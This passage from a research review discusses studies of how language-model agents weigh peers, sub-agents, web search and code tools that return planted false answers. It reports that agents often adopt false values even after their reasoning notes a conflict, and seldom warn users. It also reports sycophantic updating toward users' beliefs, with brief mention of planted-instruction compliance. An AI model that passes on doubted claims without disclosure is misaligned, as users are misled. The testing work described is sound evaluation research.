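The peers in KAIROS are also wrong most of the time. Each one is equally likely to repeat the model's answer, give a tempting wrong answer, or give a third response that is correct only if the model was wrong. On questions with at least three options, a peer is right about one time in three, whether or not the model is. Song and colleagues found that after seeing their peers' answers, models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. But even a model that weighed its peers sensibly could lose accuracy, because it can't tell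 from the history how often they are wrong now.

Fine-tuning the models on correct answers raised utility by 6.6 points but lowered resistance by 16.3 points. The models seem to have become more willing to accept their peers' answers without getting much better at telling good answers from bad.

In *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026), a peer's past accuracy predicts its present accuracy. In the harder of the paper's two main set-ups, one of four peers is right in all five earlier rounds and the current one, while the other three are always wrong. The agent sees the peers' earlier answers but isn't told which were correct, so it has to work that out from its own knowledge.

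Most models could pick out the reliable peer from the history. GPT-5-mini identified it in 99% of cases on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and in 90% on GPQA, a harder set of science questions. Qwen3-8B, after training for the task, identified it in 87% and 40% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. An agent can judge a peer's record only as well as it can judge the peer's past answers, so it has the most trouble telling which peer to trust on the subjects where it most needs help.

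To test whether models use their peers' past records, Zhou and colleagues reversed the peers' roles in the final round, so that the reliable peer was wrong and an unreliable one was right. An agent that relies on the record should then do much worse. The reversal had little effect on two 3-billion-parameter models trained to answer from a single prompt containing the history and the current round. When the peers explained their reasoning, Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 81.1% on mathematics problems and rose slightly on programming problems. These models evaluated the explanations and made little use of the record. When every peer was wrong in the final round, Qwen's accuracy on the mathematics problems fell to 48.7%.

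Zhou and colleagues then split the task in two. The model first sees only the history and writes an assessment of each peer, or names the best one. It then answers the current question with that assessment in place of the history. Under this procedure, Gemini 3 Flash relied heavily on the history. Its accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 86% when it answered alone, 97% with the reliable peer behaving as usual and 47% with the roles reversed. GPT-5-mini's figures were 80%, 86% and 81%.

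The reversal hurt GPT-5-mini less than Gemini, but GPT-5-mini also gained much less from a peer that was right. Based on Gemini's results, relying this heavily on the peer helps overall if the peer is right more than about 78% of the time. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate reliability from a short record, adds one success and one failure to the observed results. The estimate for a peer with five correct answers out of five is therefore six in seven, or 86%. On that estimate, Gemini's reliance was reasonable, even though it hurt the model's performance badly in the reversed rounds.

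Zhou and colleagues tested the larger models only with the two-step procedure, so we don't know whether those models would also ignore a history placed in the same prompt as the question. The test sets were small, with 90 questions from MMLU-Pro and 40 from GPQA.

In another set-up, Zhou and colleagues used four different models as peers, the strongest of which was Gemini 3 Flash. When Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro were the models being tested, they gained little from this peer's answers, even when they could tell which peer was strongest. The researchers suggest that this is because the peer knew much the same things as the two models.

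### Paying to check a teammate

When an agent can pay to check a teammate's work, it shows trust each time it chooses not to. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) bases a measure on this idea, using a game in which four agents must find a four-part password to escape from a room. Each agent can solve one arithmetic puzzle, which supplies one part of the password. For the other parts, it sees which agents have endorsed an answer but not the answer itself. In each round, an agent can pass, pay one of its four coins to see another agent's puzzle and solve it independently, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees every surviving agent, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. Agents that escape keep their remaining coins as their score.

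Agents A, B and C run on the model being tested. Agent D follows a script that sets which games it gets right and which it gets wrong. Nobody tells the other agents when D is wrong, so they can detect an error only when one of them checks D's puzzle and gets a different answer, or when a volunteer dies.

Some models check more than others regardless of what their teammates do, so Chen compares each model with a memoryless copy of itself, which reasons normally within a game but remembers nothing from earlier games. Chen measures trust as how much less the model with memory checks than the memoryless copy does. The table gives the average number of checks per game and the share of them aimed at D for both versions, using only games in which D was right.

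| Model | Checks, no memory | Checks, D always right | Change | Checks, after D fails in game 1 | Share on D, no memory | Share on D, after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 2.11 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 2.19 | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 1.18 | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 2.76 | 3% | 28% |
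| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 2.32 | 14% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 5.17 | 26% | 22% |

With a reliable D, the four more capable models cut their checking by roughly 60% to 85%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's checking barely changed. GPT-5.4 mini's drop was in between, and the paper is inconsistent about whether it could be due to chance. Each model played only five series of games with a reliable D and ten with each pattern of failures, so small differences between models mean little.

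Failures by D brought back some of the checking. When D was right for three games and then failed twice, Opus averaged 2.51 checks over the games in which D was right, and Sonnet averaged 2.87. When D failed only in the first game, Opus and GPT-5.1 checked less over the next ten games than their memoryless copies did, but more than with a D that never failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked about as much as its memoryless copy.

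Chen also looked at which agents the models checked after that single failure, and concluded that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrated on D, the agent that had failed, while Opus and Sonnet re-checked the whole team. This is clear for GPT-5.1, which aimed nearly half of its checks at D. It is less clear for Gemini, which aimed 28% of its checks at D. An even spread over the four puzzles would give D 25%, which is about what D got from Opus and Sonnet. Gemini stands out mainly because its memoryless copy aimed only 3% of its checks at D.

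Two failures close together had a more lasting effect than two spread apart. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D when D failed in games 1 and 2, but 24% when D failed in games 1 and 5. For Opus, the shares were 53% and 37%. The timing of the failures changed which agents the models checked, while the total number of checks stayed almost the same.

This comparison is slightly unfair, because Chen averages over all the games in which D was right, and when the failures are spread out, three of those games come before the second failure. But an agent that simply counted D's results and applied Laplace's rule would estimate D's reliability at 58% on average with the early pair of failures and 61% with the spread pair, a gap that seems too small to explain Sonnet's behaviour. Chen suggests that agents remember each teammate as a short story, and that two failures in a row make a firmer story than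 two isolated ones. Two failures in a row may also be easier to trace to D, since nobody announces them.

Clustering D's failures does not always make a model more suspicious of it. When the two adjacent failures came in games 4 and 5, after three good games, Opus aimed 27% of its checks at D, a smaller share than when the failures were spread out. That average includes the three games before the first failure, but even in the last three games the share was 39%, compared with 55% when D had failed at the start. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were instead more suspicious of D by the end when it had failed after a good record than when it had failed at the start.

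The game rewards agents that volunteer. GPT-5.1 scored highest under every pattern of failures, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lowest. Across the series in which D failed, Flash made three times as many checks per game as GPT-5.1 and volunteered half as often. Random elimination, which happens when nobody volunteers, caused 99% of Flash's deaths, and wrong passwords caused 1%. But random elimination was the main cause of death for every model. Chen also did not vary how much Flash checked, so heavy checking may have caused its indecision, or weak planning may have caused both. A game with a deadlier password and no penalty for waiting could also have produced a different ranking. The order of the models between GPT-5.1 and Flash changed with the pattern of failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost level with GPT-5.1 when D was always right, but came fifth of six when D's two failures were spread apart.

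### Does less checking mean more trust?

Chen gives four criteria for counting reduced checking as trust. The reduction should depend on history, be specific to a partner, involve a real downside, and be separable from competence. The results meet some of these criteria better than others.

There is good evidence that most of the capable models based their checking on D's history. Opus, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked much more when D had failed than when it had not. If the models had learned from memory only that the puzzles are easy or that checking wastes coins, D's failures would not have made this difference. Sonnet is an exception, because after D failed once in the first game, it made 2.19 checks per game, almost exactly as many as when D never failed. It did respond when D failed later.

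The 60% to 85% figures are weaker evidence of specificity than they appear, because most of the drop was in checks on the other two agents, which ran on the same model as the agent checking them. The drop in checks on D can be estimated by multiplying the number of checks by the share aimed at D. When D was reliable, Opus made about 3.5 fewer checks per game, of which only about 1.0 would have been on D. GPT-5.1 made about 2.4 fewer, of which about 0.1 would have been on D. Checking the other two agents less may have been sensible, since they had also built up good records, but it means that the figures measure trust in the team. The models' responses to failures are better evidence of specificity. GPT-5.1 focused on D after one failure, and the two Claude models did so after two early failures.

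Each check uses a quarter of an agent's coins, and a wrong password is fatal. Chen kept the price of a check and the penalty for a wrong password fixed, so we can't tell whether the models would check less if checks were more expensive, or more if fixing an error did less harm than leaving it uncorrected.

The design only partly separates trust from competence. The puzzles change every game and the answers stay hidden, so an agent can't already know D's answer and skip the check for that reason. But it still needs skill to infer from conflicting endorsements, or from a dead volunteer, that D was at fault. An agent that reasons poorly about these clues might keep trusting a bad partner, or keep checking a good one, without having weighed the partner's reliability at all.

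### When the best action is known

Chen's game shows how much each model reduced its checking, but not how much it should have. Chu and Huang use 324 scenarios in which this can be calculated. In each scenario, an agent decides three times in a row whether to rely on partners, check them, help them or do without them. The prompt states every price and probability, and Chu and Huang worked through all possible sequences of actions and results, so they can calculate the cost of any choice.

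In one scenario, an agent has to complete three jobs. The first and third are of type X and the second is of type Y. The agent can delegate each job to a partner for free or pay for a backup that always succeeds. There is a 70% chance that the partner is good at X. A good partner succeeds 90% of the time and a weak one 30% of the time. After the first job, there is a 40% chance that a software change resets the partner's ability at X, making it equally likely to be good or weak.

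If the partner succeeds at the first job, the probability that it is good at X rises to 0.875, and the possible software change then lowers it to 0.725. This gives the partner a 0.735 chance of completing the last job. Failure at that job costs 12, so delegating it has an expected cost of 3.18. The backup costs 3.50, so the agent should delegate. If the partner fails at the first job, delegating the last one has an expected cost of 5.88, and the agent should buy the backup. The result of the Y job should not affect the decision, because ability at Y is separate from ability at X.

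A choice can affect later costs, so the score has to look ahead. Let *h* be everything the agent has seen so far, *a* an action, *c* the immediate cost, and *o* what the agent observes next. Then

*Q*(*h*, *a*) = E[*c* | *h*, *a*] + Σₒ P(*o* | *h*, *a*) · *V*(*h*, *a*, *o*)

*V*(*h*) = the lowest *Q*(*h*, *a*) among the available actions

regret = *Q*(*h*, *a*) − *V*(*h*)

*Q* is the expected cost of taking an action now and making the best choices afterwards, *V* is the expected cost of the best action, and regret is how much more the agent's choice costs than the best one. At the start of the example, delegating has an expected total cost of 6.63 and buying the backup has one of 7.54, so an agent that buys the backup has a regret of 0.91. About three quarters of that regret is the extra expense on the first job, and the rest is the lost value of seeing how the partner performs.

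The table shows the main results for seven models. Regret is a percentage of the gap between the best and worst actions. The text below the table explains the last two columns.

| Model | Best action chosen | All three steps right | Regret | Needless tests (of 32) | Chose to learn (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 96.9% | 0.2% | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 81.5% | 3.7% | 26 | 12 |
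| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 74.7% | 3.0% | 13 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 77.8% | 1.2% | 5 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 62.3% | 6.7% | 29 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 56.5% | 5.2% | 14 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 58.3% | 8.0% | 21 | 0 |

At least 41 of DeepSeek's 77 errors were answers that the scoring program could not read, so its accuracy partly reflects formatting.

The models usually responded to evidence in the right direction. Chu and Huang wrote 36 pairs of histories that should lead either to different choices or to the same one. Gemini, Sonnet and DeepSeek changed or kept their choice as they should in every pair, but Sonnet made the best choice for both histories in only 31 pairs. In one pair, the agent should keep a basic contract if the partner's work passes a check, and move to a more expensive contract that rewards performance if it fails. Sonnet and Gemini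 moved to the performance contract after a pass and bought a guaranteed one after a failure. They were too cautious in both cases, but a test that only checked whether they reacted to the evidence would have passed them.

Needless testing was more common. In 74 scenarios, the agent can pay to test one of two partners, or channels, and the game may then replace one of them. A test is worth its price in 42 of these scenarios but not in the other 32. Six of the seven models bought a total of 108 needless tests, 107 of them on the channel that would not change. The models' choices seem to reflect that a result about a stable partner stays useful for longer, but not whether it is useful enough to justify the price. In 61 cases, the test was not worth buying at any price because it could not lower later costs.

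In one of these scenarios, an archive team can pay 0.30 to test a junior source. Even if the team makes the best choices afterwards, the result lowers its expected later losses by only 0.046. The expected total cost is 10.009 without the test and 10.262 with it, so buying the test has a regret of 0.254, which is the fee minus the saving. Sol skipped the test, and the other six models bought it. A tester who scored only the later steps would miss this mistake in a model like Gemini, which made the best choices after the test came back.

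Comparing how often a model skipped needless and useful tests shows whether it was selective. Sonnet skipped the test in 3 of the 32 scenarios where it was needless and 2 of the 42 where it was worth buying, so it hardly distinguished between them. DeepSeek skipped 22 of the needless tests and only 2 of the useful ones. Haiku made both kinds of mistake, buying 21 needless tests and skipping 8 useful ones.

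An agent can also learn about a partner by working with it. In 15 scenarios, the best first choice has a slightly higher immediate cost but reveals information that improves later decisions. In one, an agent planning a route can reserve two advisers' routes at an expected cost of 1.837, or use one adviser's route at 1.860. Reserving both reveals only whether at least one was good, while using one shows how good that adviser is and lowers the expected total cost of all three steps from 9.282 to 8.681. Sonnet made the better long-term choice in only one of the 15 scenarios. But when seven of them offered similar information as a paid audit worth its price, Sonnet bought it every time. Sonnet also bought many worthless tests, so it may simply favour anything that looks like an inspection.

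Bad estimates of the partner's reliability do not explain all of these errors. In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities a perfect reasoner would have reached. Among the decisions they could compare directly, this fixed four of Luna's errors but caused three new ones, and fixed six of Haiku's but caused five. These numbers are small, but they suggest some models have trouble turning a correct estimate into a choice.

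Sol's near-perfect score shows that a model can act on the right degree of trust when it knows the rules. It doesn't show that Sol could judge a real colleague, because the test stated that the partner had a 70% chance of being good, and no such figure is available for a real colleague. Each model also attempted each scenario only once. Chen's agents had to work out that a teammate had failed, which is closer to ordinary work, but nobody calculated how they should have responded. A test could combine the two approaches by hiding the partner's reliability from the agent while letting the tester calculate the best response to what the agent has seen.

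### Honest teams with bad information

A generally reliable agent can still mislead its teammates if it has read something false. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, using MINT, a collection of 10,278 misleading passages written by language models. Three agents running on the same model debate a question for up to five turns, then either vote or take the last speaker's answer as the consensus. One, two or all three have read a false passage relevant to the question, but none tries to deceive.

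A team with one misinformed member can look resistant to misinformation when it is only outvoting that member. Suppose an agent answers two-option questions correctly 80% of the time, but only 30% of the time after reading a false passage. If three such agents answer independently and one has read the passage, their majority vote is right 74% of the time. The team seems to have resisted most of the effect of the false passage, although its members never communicated.

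Becker and colleagues therefore compare each debate with a vote among three independent answers from the same model, where the same number of answerers were shown the passage. When one agent was misinformed, debate was never clearly better than this vote for any of the three models, and on moral questions it was worse by 7 to 12 points. When two or three were misinformed, debate often did better, by up to 24 points when the agents voted at the end. Discussion could correct some errors even when most or all of the agents were misinformed, but a lone misinformed agent did more harm when the others listened to it.

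When an informed agent disagreed with a teammate, it was no more likely to adopt the teammate's answer if that teammate was the misinformed agent. More agents switched to the misinformed agent's answer because it disagreed with them far more often than other teammates did. Speaking order also mattered, as page order did in the SMeL Test. The other agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, and in at most 17% when it spoke first.

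These results reveal little about whether agents trust the right teammates, because the agents could not know who had read a false passage. The debates also used only passages that two other models had judged misleading, so the measured harm is greater than an average falsehood would cause. On two of the three kinds of question, those passages did much more damage to single agents than the rest of the collection did.

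Becker and colleagues also added one sentence to the prompt, warning that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning raised accuracy under voting by up to 18 points. It caused no clear loss of accuracy when the passages were true. However, the warning casts doubt only on the passage and does not help the agents tell which teammates to believe.

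## Comparing trust across tools, pages and agents

In September 2026, Yang and colleagues tested 14 models with planted errors from three kinds of source: web searches, a program that runs code, and another agent. GPT-5.4-mini repeated the error in 72% of cases when it came from a web search, 49% when it came from the program, and 24% when it came from the other agent. The searches concerned facts about the world, while the program did arithmetic and the other agent summarised papers and novels. Any of these differences could have produced the gap, so the figures may not mean that the model trusts web pages most and other agents least.

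### Three tools and their planted errors

For web search, Yang and colleagues used 418 questions from FreshQA, a set of factual questions sorted by how quickly their answers change. Agents could search any number of times, and a language model rewrote the results to support one false answer. That answer was plausible (a former German chancellor in place of the current one), unrelated (the number 11 as the chancellor's name) or invented (a non-existent person or an absurd date).

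In the sub-agent test, the main agent had to summarise three documents and could delegate each one to another agent. It got back five sentences per document and never saw the document. The 45 documents used in the test were novels, well-known papers, and papers published after the models' training ended. In one version, a false claim replaced a main claim. For example, the summary of *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the Transformer, had convolution in place of attention. Another version kept the true claims and added a false one.

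The code executor ran 300 calculations, from additions to logarithms. The testers' software multiplied or divided every number in the output by a fixed factor, between 1.01 and 2 for small errors and between about 2 and 101 for large ones. It also reversed the sign of half the results.

The table gives averages over the 14 models.

| | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without the tool | 54.7% | 28.8% | 85.3% |
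| Adoption: plausible answer, replaced claim or small error | 68.0% | 40.1% | 35.5% |
| Override, same errors | 56.4% | 26.8% | 33.5% |
| Adoption: unrelated answer, added claim or large error | 12.6% | 27.3% | 24.5% |
| Adoption: invented answer | 36.9% | – | – |

The four GPT models stand out in the arithmetic test. They solved 85% to 94% of the problems without the tool, but gave the false value on 49% to 60% of those they could solve.

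Yang and colleagues also gave 90 of the search questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These stronger models, which still trail the best models of late 2026, adopted the plausible false answer 49% to 59% of the time. Their override rates were 33% to 40%, but each model answered each question only once without the tool, and the margins of error are wide, with a 95% interval of 14% to 55% for Sonnet 5.

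Not all of this is over-trust. In the search test, the software removed the right answer from every rewritten result, so a second search could only return more results that agreed with the first. Suppose an agent's memory is right on 90% of such questions and a search is right on 95%. If they disagree and there are only two candidate answers, the search is right with probability 0.68, so the agent should accept the search result even though its memory is usually right.

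Over-trust is clearer when the error is easy to see. Agents gave unrelated answers such as "11" in about one case in eight. In the arithmetic test, they adopted 56.3% of small errors that kept the right sign and 14.7% of those that reversed it. Accepting a result that is off by a few per cent may be reasonable, because code executors rarely make such errors, but an agent can usually tell from the question whether the answer should be negative.

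### Why the three rates are not a ranking

The size and kind of error affect adoption more than the tool does. Replacing the plausible answer with an unrelated one lowers adoption in the search test by 55 percentage points, while the gap between search and code is only 33 points. It also changes how the tools rank, with search having the highest adoption rate in the table's second row and the lowest in its fourth. A tester could therefore make web search look like the most or least trusted source by choosing which error to plant.

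Models also know more about some questions than others. They adopted the sub-agent's false claim in 24% of cases for well-known papers and 55% for papers published after their training. In the search test, models that knew more answers without the tool tended to adopt fewer false answers. The rank correlation between answers known and false answers adopted, calculated from the published figures, is −0.72. (A rank correlation is 1 if two measures rank the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and near 0 if they are unrelated.) In the arithmetic test it is only −0.10, so a difference between search and code scores partly reflects what the models know.

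Summaries can also leave claims out, which complicates the comparison. Yang and colleagues also tested six of the models with correct returns. The correct answer reached the user in 94% of search cases and nearly 100% of arithmetic cases, but the sub-agent's correct claim appeared in only 68% of final summaries. These six models adopted 39% of the sub-agent's false claims and 40% of the code executor's false results, but these similar rates don't imply equal trust. The models passed on the sub-agent's false claims 57% as often as its correct ones, and the code executor's false results 40% as often as its correct ones.

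The order changed again on other tasks. In one, a sub-agent read a long document and reported on it so that the main agent, which had little other information, could answer a four-option question. Seven models adopted the planted error in 94.7% of cases. On arithmetic word problems, seven models adopted the code executor's error in 21.5% of cases. The override rate in the reading task was 91.9%, but a model that guesses among four options has a 16% chance of passing the test for knowing the answer, so some of the overridden answers were probably lucky guesses.

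### Whether models keep their rank

Even if the rates for different tools are not comparable, the models could still rank in the same order for each tool. The table shows how often each model adopted plausible answers from search, the sub-agent's replaced claims and small errors from the code executor.

| Model | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 83.4% | 40.5% | 60.4% |
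| Qwen3-30B | 81.9% | 42.2% | 52.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 81.4% | 54.9% | 54.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 78.9% | 61.4% | 21.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.2% | 28.6% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 75.7% | 38.6% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 72.0% | 23.9% | 48.8% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.7% | 49.9% | 4.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0% | 22.5% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 63.1% | 32.5% | 39.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 61.4% | 49.0% | 48.4% |
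| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 57.7% | 35.5% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.0% | 45.4% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 41.1% | 36.4% | 8.3% |

Yang and colleagues do not report how well the three rankings agree. Rank correlations calculated for this report from their adoption rates are 0.67 between search and code, 0.24 between search and sub-agent, and −0.04 between sub-agent and code. Override rates give a similar pattern, with correlations of 0.63, 0.11 and −0.18 in the same order.

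Models that resisted false search results therefore tended to resist false calculations too, but neither score predicts much about how a model treats a sub-agent. Muse Glimmer 30B adopted the fewest errors from the code executor and the third most from the sub-agent. GPT-OSS-120B showed almost the opposite pattern. A developer who chose a model for delegated work by its score with the code executor would have chosen Muse, even though 11 of the other 13 models adopted fewer errors from the sub-agent.

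Fourteen models are too few for firm conclusions. The approximate 95% intervals for the correlations are 0.2 to 0.9 for search and code, −0.3 to 0.7 for search and sub-agent, and −0.6 to 0.5 for sub-agent and code. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation assumes the models are independent and eight of the 14 belong to the Qwen and GPT families. Leaving out Muse alone changes the correlation between sub-agent and code from −0.04 to 0.12.

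The low correlations could also come from noise. The sub-agent test uses only 45 documents, and its average adoption rate has a margin of error of about eight points, compared with three for the other two tests. Random error in a score weakens its correlations with other scores. The higher correlation could also have another explanation, since generally more capable models might resist both kinds of error without having a common attitude to sources. These correlations are not enough to determine whether a lasting disposition explains the scores, but they do show that a score for one kind of source is a poor substitute for testing another.

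### Moving one claim between channels

A better comparison keeps the question, the false claim, the model and the instructions the same and changes only the channel that delivers the claim. In the loan example, $433.33 could come from the calculator, a web page, a second agent or the user. The tester should also send the correct $386.66 through each channel, because an agent might rely on one channel more whether its figure is right or wrong. Some difference between channels can be justified, since calculators are better at arithmetic than strangers' web pages. The tester therefore has to state how reliable each source is or work out how large a difference is warranted.

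One experiment by Yang and colleagues comes close to this design. Six models had to find a literary fact, look up a value for it in a table and do a calculation. The same false facts came from a web search in one version and a sub-agent in the other. The models adopted them in 62.6% of search cases and 49.1% of sub-agent cases, a gap of 13.5 points. The gap for the same six models in the main tests was 38 points. Most of the apparent preference for search over sub-agents may therefore have come from differences between the tasks in the main tests, though this experiment used only nine facts.

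In another experiment, six models received the false content in three ways: through a tool, in the user's message, or under the heading "Context", which many systems use for retrieved documents. The table gives the adoption rates.

| Original source | Through the tool | From the user | Under a context heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Sub-agent | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
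| Code executor | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

For search, the averages are similar, but individual models showed opposite effects. Gemma 4 31B adopted the false answer more often when it came from the user (84%) than from the tool (66%), while GPT-OSS-20B adopted it less often from the user (75%) than from the tool (81%).

In arithmetic, the models seem to have used the user's correct numbers and rejected almost all the false ones, which is close to ideal. They were right about 97% of the time when the user's number was correct, compared with 86% when they had no number, so they were not simply ignoring the user's numbers.

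The results don't show that the tool channel itself makes a false number 20 times more persuasive. The user stated the number without saying that a program had calculated it, and a person's unexplained figure for a logarithm deserves less weight. The instructions may have differed too. The tool prompt includes an instruction to solve the problem using the tool, while the no-tool prompt includes an instruction for the model to solve the problem itself. Yang and colleagues used the no-tool prompt for the user and context versions of the search test. If they did the same for arithmetic, the models without the tool were told directly to work out an answer, which would expose the error.

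An agent that delegates a calculation without doing its own is still relying on the tool, but the remedy would be to have it do a rough calculation first rather than persuade it that the tool is unreliable. To distinguish a failure to calculate from too much trust in the tool, a tester could give the agent the same tool and instructions in every condition. Access to a tool affects an agent's behavior even when the agent doesn't need the tool. In *Same Payload, Different Channel* (2026), a study of planted instructions, merely making tools available raised one group of models' compliance with an instruction in the user's message from 24.3% to 52.5%.

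Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, kept more of the evidence fixed. They took multiple-choice questions that four models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, had answered correctly, and added support for a tempting wrong option. The support was the user's own belief, the user's report that a lookup tool had returned that option, or an actual tool result. The tool result had much more influence than the user's belief, but for most models, the user's report of a tool result had nearly as much influence as an actual one. Most of the effect therefore comes from learning that a lookup tool gave the answer, and only a small part comes from the channel itself.

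Politeness towards the user doesn't explain much either. In one condition, Shapira and colleagues told the models that only an independent grader would see their answers, and the user's false belief had about the same effect as before. However, the researchers also told the models that the tool looks up the answer to the current question. This makes it unusual, closer to an answer key than to a search engine, so its results may deserve more trust than most. The models also had to reply with a single letter, so they couldn't add a warning.

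When the questions were matched, the differences between models were also similar across sources. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 78%. Opus 5 also followed a credible source much less often, even when the source was correcting a mistake (27% against 98% for Sonnet 5). This looks more like a general resistance to changing answers than skill at judging sources. Shapira and colleagues note that the difference could also reflect how firmly each model held its first answer.

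Results from one model may not carry over to another. *Oracle Poisoning* (2026) supplied the same false data as plain text and through a tool. Two models responded almost identically to both, while GPT-5.1 was misled only through the tool. There may also be no single order in which agents rank sources. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) tested conflicts between an agent's stored memory and a written procedure for the task. Agents followed the procedure in 28% to 97% of the runs with a clear outcome, depending on the model and the subject of the conflict, and every model favoured memory in at least one kind of conflict.

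### When the comparison condition is too weak

A test that moves the same claim between channels can still mislead. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) reports three studies of Claude Opus 5, run in August 2026. The model had to give the colour code of an invented item (AMBER, ORCHID or SABLE) or abstain. Each conversation contained a tool result followed by an assistant statement, which was text presented as the model's own earlier message. In one condition the tool result gave a false code for the item, and in another the assistant statement did. In each case, the other message was about an unrelated item.

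In the first study, the model adopted the false code from the tool result in 14 of 24 trials and from the assistant's statement in none of 22. In a second study four days later, the counts were 7 of 24 and 0 of 24, respectively (p = 0.005). These results suggest that models trust tool results more than plain text, but more testing was needed to support that conclusion.

The first study also included a condition in which neither message gave a code for the item. The model never produced the false code there either, so the assistant's statement had no more effect than giving no code. The system message told the model it could use both kinds of text, but the user asked it to retrieve only the tool's record. Both studies therefore compared a record the user had asked for with a statement the user never mentioned.

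In the third study, Bronder had the user announce two records in advance, one from the tool and one in plain text. Both arrived in the same message with the same fields, and the false code appeared in only one of them. The model adopted the code in 57 of 60 trials when it came from the tool and in all 60 when it came from the plain text. Evidently, plain text could mislead the model as effectively as the tool once the user had told the model to read it.

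The third study does not prove that the two channels are equal, because the text was already at 100% and the tool result could not have done better even with more authority. A useful comparison needs rates somewhere in the middle, which a tester could get by adding some evidence for another code. It also needs a condition with no claim, because only that condition revealed how weak the original comparison was.

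The fall from 14 to 7 adoptions in four days is another reason not to compare scores from separate tests. Bronder could not tell whether the fall came from chance, new item names or a change in how Anthropic was running the model. In the third study, trials of the two conditions ran next to each other, so a change over time would have affected both about equally.

Adopting the code was not over-trust in any of these studies, because the model had no evidence that the code was false. In an earlier run, Bronder also gave the model a reliable tool for checking codes. The model used it in all 144 conversations and answered correctly every time. That set-up differed in other ways, and the model lost nothing by checking, but the result shows that a high adoption rate in a test with no means of checking is little evidence of whether a model would check if it could.

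### What the agent tells the user

An agent that adopts a doubtful claim can still warn the user, but the agents that Yang and colleagues tested seldom did. Across search and arithmetic, they gave warnings in 4.2% of the final answers that contained a false value. Most of the warnings came from Muse, which gave one in 53% of such search answers but in none of the 37 such arithmetic answers that the judge could assess. Without Muse, the rate was 1.5%. These figures all come from runs with false returns, so they do not show whether Muse also warns users about correct results.

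The agents often detected a problem. Nearly every model called the code executor more often when its results were false. Two Qwen models, whose full reasoning was available, mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of the arithmetic runs in which they then gave the false value. They had written down the correct value in 73% and 64% of those runs, so the failures were seldom caused by an inability to do the sum. Such failures were not typical of Qwen3-235B, which adopted small arithmetic errors in only 19% of cases with thinking on.

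Yang and colleagues could read only summaries of the GPT and Gemini models' reasoning, and many runs had no summary. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mentioned a conflict in 63% of its search summaries, but only 43 of 519 runs had a summary. The much lower rates for the GPT models, between 4% and 15%, may mean that the models noticed fewer conflicts or that the summaries left them out.

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents rarely stopped consulting a source that returned nothing helpful, even after they had judged its results useless. Models that copied wrong calculator results and fan fiction into their answers had already shown a similar gap between judging a source and using it.

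An agent could also express doubt by stating low confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, how confident it was in its answers. The model answered factual questions with and without web search, and mathematics problems with and without a code interpreter. The table gives its average stated confidence on the questions it got wrong in all three conditions.

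| Question set | No tool | Tool, no extra training | Tool, after training to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search: Natural Questions | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| Search: HotpotQA | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| Code: AIME 2024 | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| Code: AIME 2025 | 96.8% | 90.4% | 87.9% |
| Code: MATH-500 | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

Using search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues report the same pattern in a 72-billion-parameter model. They suggest this happens because a faulty program often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something related to the question, which the model mistakes for support.

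This explanation is plausible, but the experiment used different questions for each tool. With a tool and no extra training, the model's confidence in its wrong answers was between 90% and 92% on all five question sets. The trends up to that point were opposite only because the model, without a tool, was more confident in its wrong mathematics answers than in its wrong factual answers. Using code also lowered its accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.4% to 48.6%, so it may have lost confidence because its programs kept failing. The two tools led to clearly different confidence levels only after training.

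Questions that either tool could answer, such as the payment on a standard loan, would show whether the tool itself causes the difference in confidence. The difference may not matter much to users, because a model that is 87% confident in its wrong answers gives them hardly more warning than one that is 97% confident.

### What changes an agent's reliance

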